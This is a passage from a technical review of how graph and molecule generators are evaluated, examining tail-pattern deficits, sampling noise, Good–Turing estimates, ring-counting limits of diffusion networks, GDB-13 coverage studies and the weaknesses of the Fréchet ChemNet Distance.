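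Only 31.7% of the generated molecules were copies, yet the rank correlation was 0.976, about as high as on the small benchmarks. To check whether the copies explained the high correlation, Yamada and Sugiyama scored the new molecules alone. For three model sizes, the correlation for the new molecules was within 0.026 of the correlation for all the molecules. They take this as evidence that a language model can learn common substructures without copying whole molecules, if the training set is large enough.

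The comparison does support that, but its correlations for all the molecules are about 0.8, far below the 0.976 of the main result. Yamada and Sugiyama attribute the gap to the use of a single reference sample, but their five reference samples gave correlations that typically differed by only 0.005, so some other difference in the calculation is a more likely cause. That difference probably affects both sides of the comparison, so the similarity between the new molecules and the whole sample may well hold, but nothing directly confirms the figure of 0.976 for new molecules.

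Stratified, the results for the language model and DiGress are:

| Stratum | Missing mass, language model | Missing mass, DiGress | Divergence, language model | Divergence, DiGress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0% | 46.5% | 0.0003 | 0.20 |
| Torso | 0.45% | 77.7% | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| Tail | 6.9% | 86.0% | 0.026 | 0.49 |

Yamada and Sugiyama conclude that the language model fails only on rare patterns, while DiGress fails everywhere. But DiGress kept the entire head on all five small benchmarks, so it is odd that it lost nearly half of the head on a much larger collection of ordinary molecules. The small sample of 200 DiGress molecules cannot explain the loss, because a pattern with 40% support would almost never fall below 10% in 200 draws. The cause may be the published DiGress model that they used, or the way its labels matched those of the training data. The 86% is therefore weak evidence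 about diffusion models in general.

The divergence in the tail adds little information beyond the missing mass. A generator that lost 6.9% of the tail but got the proportions of everything else right would have a divergence of 0.025, and the measured value is 0.026. The same calculation for DiGress gives 0.48, compared with a measured 0.49. Nearly all of the divergence therefore comes from patterns that are off the list.

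The 6.9% is based on very few patterns. The molecule training list had only about 255, so a tail of one tenth has about 26, and the language model missed roughly two of them. Yamada and Sugiyama's own counts do not fit their statement that the tail has on the order of 10,000 patterns, which they say makes the result more stable than on the small benchmarks.

The language model also made the opposite error. Over the whole list, it missed about 3 training patterns, but about 75 patterns reached 10% support among the generated molecules without reaching it in the training data. These extra patterns made up 11.5% of the generated total. The model therefore over-produced many patterns that are less common in the training data than anything in the measured tail, which a model that simply neglected rare patterns would be unlikely to do. Missing mass cannot detect this error because it only covers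 patterns on the training list.

Yamada and Sugiyama also trained models of other sizes on the molecules, from 10.5 million to 451 million parameters. With minimum DFS codes, the tail's missing mass was 17.7% for the smallest model, 19.2% for the next, 6.9% for the 132-million-parameter model and 16.1% for the largest. The headline figure of 6.9% is the best of the four. The largest model had much less training relative to its size, so they expect longer training to improve it.

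They describe the tail deficit as narrowing only marginally with size. That fits the four DFS-code models but not the models trained on action sequences, whose missing mass in the tail fell steadily from 55.6% at 4.2 million parameters to 9.3% at 420 million. In a tail of about 26 patterns, that is a drop from about 14 missing patterns to 2 or 3, while the best and worst DFS-code models differ by about 3 patterns.

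## How much of a tail deficit is sampling noise

On the large molecule collection, the 132-million-parameter language model lost about two of its 26 or so tail patterns. A perfect generator would lose some too, because a finite sample always contains some patterns slightly too often and others too rarely. The loss counts against the model only if it is larger than chance would produce in a sample of the same size.

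### Samples needed per pattern

If a pattern has support p, the chance that n independent graphs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% at about n = 3/p, so an evaluator needs about 300 graphs to be 95% sure of seeing a pattern with 1% support. If 300 generated graphs don't contain the pattern, the generator probably produces it in less than 1% of graphs, but may still produce it.

Estimating how often a pattern occurs takes many more graphs. If the pattern occurs with frequency p, the relative standard error of an estimate from n graphs is √((1 − p)/(np)), which falls to 10% at about n = 100/p.

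| Support | Graphs needed to see the pattern once (95% chance) | Graphs needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 900 |
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |

These numbers are for one pattern. An evaluator needs about 750 graphs to be 95% sure of seeing all of 100 unrelated patterns that each have 1% support.

Most studies of molecule generators use 1,000 or 10,000 molecules. Özcelik and Grisoni (2025), in *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, generated about a billion to test whether that is enough. The Fréchet ChemNet Distance, a counterpart of FID for molecules, kept improving as they added molecules from the same model and levelled off only above 10,000. In a control comparison, inactive molecules scored closer to known active ones than other active molecules did for two of three proteins, because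 the inactive set was much larger. They recommend scoring at least 100,000 molecules and always comparing sets of equal size.

### Kinds the generator has not yet shown

A pattern may be absent because the generator can't make it or because it hasn't made it yet. The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next graph is of an unseen kind. If n generated graphs include f₁ kinds that appear exactly once, that chance is about f₁/n. This is because if we pick one of the n graphs at random and treat it as the next one, its kind is absent from the rest only if it appeared once, which happens with probability f₁/n.

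*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls this chance the missing mass, but Yamada and Sugiyama use that term for a different quantity, so "unseen mass" is a safer name. The paper also describes a related formula, by Good and Toulmin, for the number of new kinds that further samples would reveal. The formula works well until the sample size has doubled and can become unstable beyond that.

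The Good–Turing estimate is fairly accurate at the usual sample sizes. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, which means a root-mean-square error of at most about 2.4 percentage points for 1,024 graphs. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) proposes alternatives with lower bias and error.

On the large molecule collection, all 1,024 generated molecules were different, so f₁/n is 1 and the next molecule would almost certainly be new. A molecule's absence from that sample is therefore no evidence that the model can't produce it. On the NCI1 benchmark, the model generated 883 different graphs. Between 742 and 882 of these appeared exactly once, which puts the unseen mass between 72% and 86%. All 883 were copies of training graphs, so most of the unseen mass was probably more copies. *NOVA*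 (2026) explains that f₁/n measures what a generator has not yet produced in a batch, not what it lacks compared with real data. The estimate also counts invalid outputs, so it is an upper bound on the unseen mass of valid graphs.

The formula assumes that each graph belongs to one kind, but a molecule contains many subgraphs. An evaluator can adapt it by counting the graphs that contain at least one subgraph found in no other graph and dividing that count by n.

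*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from kinds that never appear in a sample to kinds that appear fewer than a set number of times. This is closer to Yamada and Sugiyama's definition, which counts a pattern as missing if it falls below their 10% mining threshold.

### A threshold at 10%

Each of these tail patterns occurs in about one training graph in ten, so a perfect generator would produce it in about 100 of 1,024 graphs. The chance that the pattern would appear in none of them is effectively zero. But a pattern must occur in at least 103 generated graphs to be listed, so one that occurs in 102 (9.96%) counts as missing.

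For this reason, the paper's tail coverage rate cannot show that the models omit some patterns completely. Yamada and Sugiyama draw that conclusion from values below 1 because they describe the rate as the share of tail patterns that appear at least once in the generated set. But the formula counts the patterns on both mined lists, so it treats a pattern with 9.9% support as one that never appears.

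The binomial distribution gives the chance that a perfect generator would fall short of 103 graphs. This calculation is not in the paper.

| True support | Average number of graphs in 1,024 | Chance of counting as missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102 | 51% |
| 10.5% | 108 | 31% |
| 11% | 113 | 16% |
| 12% | 123 | 2% |

*Finding the True Frequent Itemsets* (Riondato and Vandin, 2013) describes the same problem in shopping data. In its example, an analyst looks for pairs of products that appear in more than 9.5% of 10,000 purchases. The true frequency is 10% for 1,000 pairs and 9% for 10,000 others. On average, 50 of the 10% pairs are left off the analyst's list by chance and 400 of the 9% pairs get onto it. More pairs get on than are left off because more pairs have a true frequency below the threshold. Yamada and Sugiyama's generated lists are also longer than their training lists on all five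 small benchmarks, for example 714 patterns against 634 on MUTAG.

The share of a tail that chance would remove depends on how far above 10% its patterns' supports extend. The next table assumes that supports are evenly spread within the tail. The last column is the correlation between the patterns' true supports and their supports in 1,024 graphs.

| Tail extends from 10% to | Share of the tail a perfect generator would lose | Correlation of supports |
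|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 41% | 0.15 |
| 11% | 32% | 0.29 |
| 12% | 20% | 0.51 |
| 13% | 13% | 0.66 |

The language models lost 13% to 22% of the tail on the five small benchmarks, and their rank correlations in the tail were 0.26 to 0.56. A perfect generator would get similar results if the tails extended to about 11% to 13%.

That width is plausible. If the number of patterns falls steadily as support rises, the tenth of the list with the lowest support spans at most a fifth of the distance between 10% and the list's average support. With an average of 20%, the tail would end at 12% or below. MUTAG's tail is probably narrower. With 188 graphs, the lowest supports above the threshold are 19 graphs (10.1%) and 20 graphs (10.6%), and many patterns must tie at these values. A program that copied training graphs at random would lose 46% of the patterns at 10.1% and 26% of those at 10.6%, while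 the language model lost 13.5% on average.

The large molecule collection gives a similar result. The missing patterns carry a small share of the total frequency, which suggests that the average support on that list is 19% or 20%. The tail should then end by about 12% support, and a perfect generator would lose at least a fifth of it. The language model lost 6.9%, and models of other sizes that used the same graph format lost 16% to 19%.

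Oddly, the models lost less than a perfect generator would, probably because they over-produced patterns near the threshold. Chance can lift more patterns over a threshold than it pushes below, but the 132-million-parameter model gained about 75 and lost about 3. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a lopsided result unless the number of patterns jumps sharply just under 10%. So the model probably does distort the frequencies of these patterns, but in the opposite direction from the reported deficit.

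### Swings between draws

A single sample gives a very unreliable score for the tail. On MUTAG, a sample from one model lost 50.1% of the tail (about 62 of 124 patterns), while a sample from a second model, trained the same way with a different random seed, lost 3.2% (about 4 patterns). Yamada and Sugiyama then drew five new samples from each model, and both models averaged a 13.5% loss. The two models were therefore about equally good, and the gap came from sampling.

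If the 124 patterns varied independently, such swings would almost never happen, because some patterns would rise while others fell. But the patterns overlap, so one unlucky sample can push dozens of related fragments below 10% together. The spread between the five samples roughly indicates the effective number of independent patterns in the tail.

| Benchmark | Patterns in the tail | Average loss (standard deviation over five samples) | Number of independent patterns with the same spread |
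|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 124 | 13.5% (9.9) | 12 |
| PTC_MR | about 15 | 22.0% (14.5) | 8 |
| ENZYMES | about 9,500 | 13.2% (7.6) | 20 |
| PROTEINS | about 7,000 | 15.9% (5.6) | 43 |
| NCI1 | about 80 | 19.9% (7.5) | 28 |

The last column is calculated from the published standard deviations, which are uncertain because they come from only five samples. Even so, the thousands of tail patterns on ENZYMES provide about as much evidence as 20 unrelated ones would.

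The molecule results are probably no steadier, since their tail has about 26 patterns, not the 10,000 that the paper mentions. That figure may be the number of molecules in each reference sample, given by mistake. The published error of 1.7 points on the 6.9% loss comes from varying the reference sample for the same 1,024 generated molecules, so it leaves out variation between generated samples, which is the larger source of noise. Even if the 26 patterns were independent, chance alone would change the number lost by about 2 from one generated sample to the next. The differences of up to 3 patterns between models of different sizes are therefore probably noise.

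For the tail, Yamada and Sugiyama recommend the variant of the rank correlation that gives missing patterns a support of zero, and report that its standard deviation is typically 1.5 to 5 times smaller. On MUTAG the standard deviation fell from 0.30 to 0.11, but on the other four benchmarks it fell by less than a fifth. With the action-sequence format it rose on three of five. The variant makes sense because it ranks the same set of patterns in every sample, but it doesn't solve the main problem, which is that even a perfect generator will put patterns in the wrong order when all their true supports lie within a point or two of each other.

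### Decoding settings and a 1% threshold

Missing mass also depends on how the evaluator samples from the model. Besides the standard setting, which keeps at most the 50 likeliest symbols at each step, Yamada and Sugiyama tried sampling without limits, and sampling under the standard limits at a higher temperature (1.2 instead of 1). These are the missing masses over the whole list of patterns:

| Benchmark | Standard setting | No limits | Higher temperature |
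|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1.4% | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| PTC_MR | 0.7% | 13.3% | 26.8% |
| ENZYMES | 2.7% | 8.6% | 26.6% |
| PROTEINS | 0.5% | 4.4% | 36.3% |
| NCI1 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

If the tail is one or two points wide, a perfect generator would lose roughly 1% to 2% of the whole list by chance. The standard setting is in or near that range on every benchmark. Without limits, the losses are clearly larger on four of the five, and PTC_MR's 13.3% can't be chance. Sampling without limits draws from the distribution the model learned, so that distribution probably has real deficits. The standard setting probably hides them by encouraging the model to copy training graphs. The paper does not split these results by frequency, so they don't show whether the losses are largest in the tail.

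The effect of such limits depends on the number of symbols. Özcelik and Grisoni's models build molecules from only 33 symbols. Limiting the choice to three made the output repetitive, while limiting it to five or more changed little. Özcelik and Grisoni advise controlling variety through the temperature instead. Yamada and Sugiyama's edge-by-edge format has between 382 and 18,133 symbols, depending on the dataset, so a limit of 50 excludes most of them, including many that appear only in unusual graphs.

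Yamada and Sugiyama also lowered the mining threshold from 10% to 1% on three benchmarks. The whole-list rank correlation fell from 0.976 to 0.888 on MUTAG, from 0.987 to 0.922 on ENZYMES and from 0.990 to 0.953 on NCI1. They attribute the drop to the models' poor performance on the additional rare patterns.

Sampling noise alone would also cause a drop. A pattern with 1% support occurs in about 10 of 1,024 graphs, with a relative error of about 31%, compared with 9% for a pattern with 10% support. Even with a perfect generator, a pattern with 1.5% support would fall below the 1% threshold about one time in ten. On MUTAG, a 1% threshold also admits any subgraph found in just two molecules, so one pair of similar molecules can add many overlapping fragments to the list. The paper gives no copying baseline at this threshold, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

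More samples would narrow the uncertain zone around the threshold only slowly. It takes about 10,000 generated graphs to reduce the chance of losing a pattern with 10.5% support to 5%. Estimating the support of every pattern accurately at once takes more. *Efficient Discovery of Association Rules and Frequent Itemsets through Sampling* (2011) derives sufficient sample sizes from the VC dimension, the largest number of graphs that the patterns can divide in every possible way. For MUTAG's 634 patterns, the underlying theorem gives a sufficient sample size of about 240,000 graphs to estimate every support within half a percentage point with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer might be enough.

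An evaluator could do less work by mining the generated graphs at a 7% threshold instead of 10% and comparing the supports directly. Mining at 7% would miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the patterns with a true support of 10%. A drop from 10.5% to 9.9% would count as a small error, and a drop to 2% as a large one.

### Which deficits survive

Chance could produce tail deficits as large as those reported for the language models on the small benchmarks. NCI1 is the best direct check, because the model there behaved almost exactly like the copying baseline. It reproduced 883 different training graphs, and drawing 1,024 training graphs at random would give about 900 different ones. Its 19.9% tail loss is therefore a reasonable estimate of what copying would lose, and the losses on the other four benchmarks are similar or smaller.

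The models did neglect some whole graphs. On MUTAG, the model never reproduced 19 of the 188 training graphs, whereas copying the same number of graphs at random would miss about 2. On PTC_MR, ENZYMES and PROTEINS, the models reproduced 10% to 12% fewer distinct training graphs than random copying would. These gaps are too large for chance, but they show that the models copied some graphs more readily than others, not that they lost rare substructures.

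DiGress's deficits are harder to attribute to sampling noise. Since every tail pattern has a true support of at least 10%, a perfect generator can't lose much more than half the tail on average. DiGress lost 72% on MUTAG, 61% on NCI1 and 57% on ENZYMES. On PROTEINS it lost 47%, which is below that limit but far above the language model's 15.9%. Its 25% loss on PTC_MR is indistinguishable from noise. Each DiGress figure comes from one sample, and one of the language model's samples lost half of the MUTAG tail, so DiGress's MUTAG result is less certain than its size suggests.

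A small error in frequency can cause a large tail loss. If DiGress produced every tail pattern on NCI1 at 9.75% support, instead of slightly above 10%, it would lose about 61% of the tail.

On the large molecule collection, a perfect generator would lose perhaps 30% to 40% of the tail in a sample of 200 molecules, the size of DiGress's sample. DiGress lost 86%, more than sampling noise would explain, but it also lost nearly half of the head, so the failure is not specific to rare patterns. The smallest language model trained on action sequences lost 55.6% of the tail in a full sample of 1,024, which is probably also more than chance would cause.

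The missing control is a bootstrap for each stratum. Yamada and Sugiyama publish resampled scores only for the whole list, where they report that copying is competitive with the model on missing mass. An evaluator could compute each resample's missing mass and rank correlation separately for the head, torso and tail. Resampling whole graphs keeps the overlap between patterns, which the binomial calculation ignores. The procedure already mines each resample, so this would take little extra computation. Ten resamples are too few to show how often chance alone would produce a loss as large as the model's, and a few hundred would be better.

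## Rings and other substructures that graph and molecule generators lose

Tests that count named substructures need no mining threshold, and several have shown losses far larger than sampling noise. Some of the lost substructures are rare, but others occur in one in seven molecules or in every training graph.

### Counting one substructure at a time

In *Do Graph Diffusion Models Accurately Capture and Generate Substructure Distributions?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) count the copies of a chosen substructure, such as a six-node ring, in every training graph and every generated graph. They then compute the total variation distance between the two distributions of counts, ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|, where p(i) and q(i) are the shares of training and generated graphs that contain i copies. The score runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike support, distinguishes a molecule with one ring from a molecule with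 three.

Wang and colleagues' main test uses artificial graphs. For each of 13 substructures, they built a training set in which every graph contains exactly one copy and trained a separate model on it. The score is the share of generated graphs that don't contain exactly one copy, so a perfect generator would score 0 at any sample size. Scores above 0 are uncertain by up to about 0.05, because they generated only 100 graphs per model.

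The tests covered three diffusion models (GDSS, DiGress and GruM) and HGGT, which encodes graphs as trees. The last two columns of the table give scores for models trained on QM9, a collection of 134,000 small molecules.

| Substructure | GDSS | HGGT | DiGress | GruM | GDSS, QM9 | DiGress, QM9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Ring of 5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.141 | 0.023 |
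| Ring of 6 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Ring of 8 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Fused rings of 5 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Two fused rings of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| Line of length 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

DiGress got the triangle right in every graph but failed on two fused rings of six in 73% of graphs. Some of those graphs may contain two or more copies rather than none, so 73% is an upper limit on the omissions. Wang and colleagues call the line of length 7 "almost entirely unlearnable", which is true of GDSS and HGGT, but DiGress got it right in 72% of graphs. HGGT's scores deserve little weight. It failed on a single ring of five in 94% of graphs yet had a perfect score on two fused rings of five, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the QM9 test because of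 problems with its official code.

GruM did best, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to its use of training graphs as templates. Only about 20% of its QM9 molecules were new. A generator can therefore do well on subgraph counts by copying training graphs, as it can on subgraph frequencies.

Every training graph contained the substructure, so rarity can't explain DiGress's failures here. DiGress also lost much of the tail in the frequency-stratified test. Larger patterns tend to have lower support, so it may have lost some tail patterns because they are hard to build rather than because they are rare.

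On QM9 all the scores are small, partly because the substructures are rare and the score for omitting one is only its support, the share of molecules that contain it. With 1,000 generated molecules, a perfect generator would typically be off by about 0.0025 by chance on a substructure found in 1% of molecules. GDSS's score of 0.004 on fused five- and six-membered rings could therefore mean a slight error or a complete omission. The supports would show which, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

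Two fused six-membered rings can't occur in QM9, because they need ten non-hydrogen atoms and QM9 molecules have at most nine. The reason given for leaving them out on QM9 was that they were too rare.

GDSS's score of 0.141 on rings of five is clearly more than noise. But the claim that models that do well on the artificial graphs also do well on QM9 is only loosely true. GDSS had the best QM9 score on rings of four (0.036, against 0.045 for DiGress and 0.077 for GruM), although it was the only one of the three that failed on them in the artificial test.

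### Networks that cannot count rings

Wang and colleagues trace the failures to the neural network inside the generator, which they argue can't count the substructures it is supposed to reproduce. Their argument concerns models like GDSS. Such a model represents a graph as a matrix A₀, with a 1 for each joined pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. It adds Gaussian noise to get Aₜ = αₜA₀ + βₜ × noise, and a network learns to reverse the process. To do this, the network has to estimate the score function, the direction in which a noisy matrix becomes more probable:

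∇ log pₜ(Aₜ) = (αₜ E[A₀ | Aₜ] − Aₜ) / βₜ²

The only difficult part is E[A₀ | Aₜ], the average clean graph given the noisy one. It is a weighted average over the graphs in the training distribution. If these graphs all have the same number of nodes and edges, the weight of each graph A₀ is proportional to exp(αₜ⟨A₀, Aₜ⟩/βₜ²), where ⟨A₀, Aₜ⟩ is the sum of the noisy entries at the positions of that graph's edges.

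Wang and colleagues expand this exponential as a power series. The k-th term multiplies k noisy entries at a time, and the positions of those entries form a small graph S with at most k edges. Since the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, they average over all numberings. Each term then contains the average number of copies of S in the training graphs, multiplied by a count of S in the noisy matrix. The network needs the count for the whole graph in some terms and a separate count for each pair of nodes in others.

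So a network that can do both kinds of counting for every subgraph in the training data can represent the score function exactly. Wang and colleagues don't prove that a network without this ability must fail. Their theory also doesn't cover models like DiGress, which add noise by changing edges and node types instead of adding Gaussian values.

The formula also suggests a connection to rarity that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. The weight on S is its average count in the training graphs, so it is about 200 times smaller for a pattern found in 0.5% of graphs than for one found in all of them. A network that ignores the rare pattern would usually lose little accuracy, so training would do little to correct this.

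To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced GDSS's network with each of three others that can count more substructures. NGNN and SSWL can count rings of up to five nodes for each pair of nodes, and PPGN can count rings of up to six.

| Substructure | GDSS's own network | NGNN | SSWL | PPGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 5 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Ring of 6 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
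| Ring of 7 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Ring of 8 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Two fused rings of 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Line of length 7 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

For single rings, the failures begin just past each network's counting limit, which is good evidence that the limit causes them. But PPGN still got 81% of its graphs right on rings of eight, which it can't count, so a network doesn't seem to need to count a ring exactly to generate it. None of the three networks helped much with fused rings.

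DiGress also matched or beat GDSS with PPGN on all 13 substructures, often by a wide margin. On two fused five-membered rings, for example, DiGress failed in 36% of graphs and GDSS with PPGN in 94%. DiGress uses a graph transformer, which Wang and colleagues regard as too limited to model complex graph data accurately. The kind of noise therefore probably matters a lot too, although the two generators differ in other ways.

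Recent work has weakened the case for highly expressive networks. Revolinsky, Shomer and Tang (2026), in *Local Message-Passing for Discrete Graph Generation*, tested networks in which each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours. On QM9, the generator DeFoG produced valid molecules 18% to 39% of the time with three plain networks of this kind, and 99% of the time with GenGNN, the paper's redesigned version. GenGNN comes close to graph transformers on the standard benchmarks and generates graphs 2 to 5 times faster.

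This fits the counting explanation better than it first appears to. For each pair of nodes, GenGNN starts with the probabilities that random walks of different lengths lead from one node to the other. According to Revolinsky and colleagues, other generators use this information to approximate ring counts, so GenGNN doesn't have to work out all the counts from scratch. Its high validity also doesn't show that it produces each kind of ring at the right frequency.

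### Sampling from a complete list of molecules

Evaluators usually have only a sample of real molecules, so they can't say exactly what a generator leaves out. *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* (Arús-Pous, Blaschke and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using GDB-13, a nearly complete list of the drug-like molecules with up to 13 non-hydrogen atoms that satisfy certain chemical rules. The list contains 976 million molecules.

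They trained a recurrent neural network on a million of these molecules, chosen at random and written as SMILES strings. A SMILES string describes a walk through a molecule. It uses letters for atoms, brackets for branches, and a pair of matching digits to mark the two atoms whose bond closes a ring. They then drew 2 billion strings from the model and counted how many of the 976 million molecules appeared.

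Even an ideal sampler, which draws every molecule with equal probability, would repeat some and miss others. After k draws from N molecules, it would be expected to have produced a share of 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ of them, which is 87.1% for 2 billion draws. The trained model reached 68.9%, which is impressive for a model that saw only 0.1% of the list but well below the ideal. Validity did not reveal this shortfall, since it was above 96.5% throughout training.

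To see whether the same molecules were always missing, Arús-Pous and colleagues trained 25 models, each on a different random set of a million molecules, and drew a sample of 2 billion strings from each model. With an ideal sampler, a molecule would appear in 21.8 of the 25 samples on average, but with the trained models it appeared in 17.1. About 5.7 million molecules (0.6% of the list) never appeared. Chance can't explain their absence, because an ideal sampler would have drawn each of them about 51 times in the 50 billion draws.

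The models under-produced molecules with many rings or many heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen), partly because these molecules are rare. The fewer molecules contained a given symbol, the less often the models generated those molecules. But ring digits from 4 upwards did clearly worse than other symbols that were about equally rare, so difficulty mattered too. Arús-Pous and colleagues explain that the model has to place both digits of a pair correctly relative to each other. A 13-atom molecule with four or more rings also has a very complex shape.

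They consider this bias less important for drug discovery because most drug-like molecules have simpler structures than those in GDB-13. That may be too optimistic, since Huang and colleagues describe a growing use of fused and bridged rings.

Later in 2019 some of the same researchers found that the loss came largely from the format. One molecule can have many SMILES strings, because the walk can start at different atoms and take the branches in different orders. Researchers usually train on one standard string per molecule. In *Randomized SMILES strings improve the quality of molecular generative models*, Arús-Pous, Johansson and colleagues (2019) instead gave the model a new random string for each molecule in every pass through the data. The share of GDB-13 recovered rose from 72.8% with the best standard-string model to 83.0%, close to the ideal 87.1%. Only molecules with very many rings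 remained slightly harder to generate.

The gain was larger with less data. After training on 1,000 molecules, the model recovered 34.1% of GDB-13 with random strings and 14.5% with standard ones. DeepSMILES, which writes rings differently, did worse than standard SMILES, at 68.6%, when used for rings alone. So the digit pairs may not be the main problem, or DeepSMILES may have replaced them with something just as hard to learn.

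A generator's coverage of whole molecules doesn't determine its coverage of their parts. Zhang, Mercado and colleagues (2021) trained seven generators on a small part of GDB-13 and measured what share of GDB-13's molecules, ring systems and functional groups each one reproduced. A functional group is a small arrangement of atoms with characteristic chemical behaviour. The training set had a million molecules, according to their preprint, *Comparative Study of Deep Generative Models on Chemical Space Coverage* (2020).

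*Generating Flavor Molecules Using Scientific Machine Learning*, a later paper that reviews the results, reports that REINVENT recovered the most molecules, while GraphINVENT, which builds each molecule as a graph step by step, recovered the most ring systems and functional groups. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a second network that tries to detect fakes, recovered the fewest of all three.

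Chemists have since applied the GDB-13 method to much larger sets. In *Sampling a trillion-sized GDB-20 database of drug-like molecules by generative artificial intelligence*, models trained on random strings produced 8.1 billion different molecules in 10 billion attempts. That is less than 1% of a set of about a trillion, so the count isn't enough to tell which kinds of molecule the models under-produce.

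### Triple bonds and aromatic rings

Generators can also lose common substructures. Koczor-Benda, Gilkes and colleagues (2025), in *Structural bias in three-dimensional autoregressive generative machine learning of organic molecules*, studied G-SchNet, which builds a molecule in three dimensions, one atom at a time. They trained it on 50,000 QM9 molecules and requested 60,000 new ones. Triple bonds between carbon atoms occur in 14% of QM9 molecules but in only 3% of the generated ones. Aromatic carbon bonds, as in benzene, fell from 13% to 2%. With tens of thousands of molecules, sampling noise would change these figures by only a fraction of a percentage point.

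Four properties, including the dipole moment, had similar distributions in the real and generated molecules, so comparing them gave little sign of this loss. A simple classifier did reveal it. Koczor-Benda and colleagues trained a decision tree, which sorts molecules through a series of yes-or-no questions, to tell real molecules from generated ones, and it was right 74% of the time. One of its most useful features was the number of carbon atoms in triple bonds. Some of its accuracy came from an easier distinction, because G-SchNet could build molecules with more than the nine non-hydrogen atoms that QM9 allows.

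On OE62, a collection of larger molecules, G-SchNet instead produced almost no purely aliphatic molecules, which have no aromatic rings, and added too many heteroatoms. Koczor-Benda and colleagues retrained it on a selection of OE62 molecules that represented the different structures more evenly. This helped only partially, so giving a model more examples of an under-produced structure may not be enough.

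### Uncommon scaffolds in MAGNet's tests

Many molecule generators assemble molecules from a fixed list of common fragments. In principle, they can build anything else atom by atom. Hetzel, Sommer and colleagues (2025) tested in *MAGNet* whether these generators do so in practice. Their unit of analysis is the scaffold, the bare shape of a ring, chain or branching point without its atom and bond types. One scaffold can stand for hundreds of fragments. Their own generator, also called MAGNet, first chooses scaffolds and then fills in the atoms and bonds.

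In one test, Hetzel and colleagues checked whether models could build a given scaffold. MAGNet and its main competitors (PS-VAE, MoLeR and MiCaM) compress a molecule into a short code and learn to rebuild the molecule from it. The researchers gave each model the codes of real molecules and checked which scaffolds it recovered. MAGNet recovered more than the others, especially among uncommon scaffolds such as large rings. Because each code represents a molecule that contains the scaffold, the test distinguishes scaffolds a model cannot build from those it can build but rarely generates.

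Hetzel and colleagues also compared how often each scaffold occurs in freely generated molecules and in the training data, as a ratio of the two shares. All the models had ratios near 1 for scaffolds found in more than 10% of molecules, but the competing models typically produced too many uncommon ones. PS-VAE produced far too many uncommon rings and chains, and MoLeR and MiCaM produced too many uncommon chains. The language model of Yamada and Sugiyama made a similar error on the large molecule collection. But Hetzel and colleagues report ratios for broad categories such as rings and chains, so a surplus of one rare ring could hide the loss of another.

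When Hetzel and colleagues expanded MoLeR's fragment list from 350 to 2,000, it generated uncommon scaffolds at frequencies closer to those in the training data, but it still often failed to rebuild them on request. They suspect that MoLeR was producing these scaffolds more or less at random.

MAGNet can only use scaffolds from its training data. The other models sometimes produced scaffolds that did not exist in the data, and this restriction prevents that, but it also prevents MAGNet from producing useful new ones. The scaffolds that Hetzel and colleagues extracted from ZINC, a database of purchasable compounds, were enough to represent about 97% of the molecules in GuacaMol, another large collection, but only about 75% of those in QM9.

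### Fréchet ChemNet Distance

The Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD), the most common aggregate score for molecules, would miss most of these losses. It applies the same formula as FID to features from ChemNet, a neural network trained to predict the biological activity of molecules. Like FID, it therefore gives little weight to a missing rare group of molecules.

To test FCD, Hetzel and colleagues took 10,000 training molecules that contained only the ten most common scaffolds and scored them as if a model had generated them. The molecules scored 0.89 on the GuacaMol benchmark's scale, where 1 is best. Nine of the ten generators in the same comparison scored lower, and the tenth, a recurrent network trained on SMILES strings, scored 0.93. MoLeR scored 0.80 and MAGNet 0.76, although MAGNet matched the scaffold frequencies more closely.

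A generator limited to ten scaffolds could therefore appear to be among the best. A score for 10,000 unfiltered training molecules would strengthen the test by showing how much of the missing 0.11 came from the lost scaffolds. The number of training molecules the filter removed also matters. If most training molecules consist entirely of the ten most common shapes, the filtered sample is closer to the full data than a ten-scaffold limit suggests.

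In a second comparison, the less varied model also had the better FCD. Arús-Pous and colleagues trained two models on ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, one on standard SMILES strings and one on randomized ones. In 2 billion draws, 64% of the randomized-string model's outputs were different molecules, against 35% for the other model. But the standard-string model had an FCD of 0.071, against 0.127 for the randomized-string model (lower is better). They suggest that the standard-string model's molecules may really have been more like those in ChEMBL, or that the model had overfitted and scored better because its molecules stayed close to the training data. They computed FCD on only 75,000 molecules. Either model would probably produce few repeats in a sample that small, so the difference in variety would hardly affect the score.

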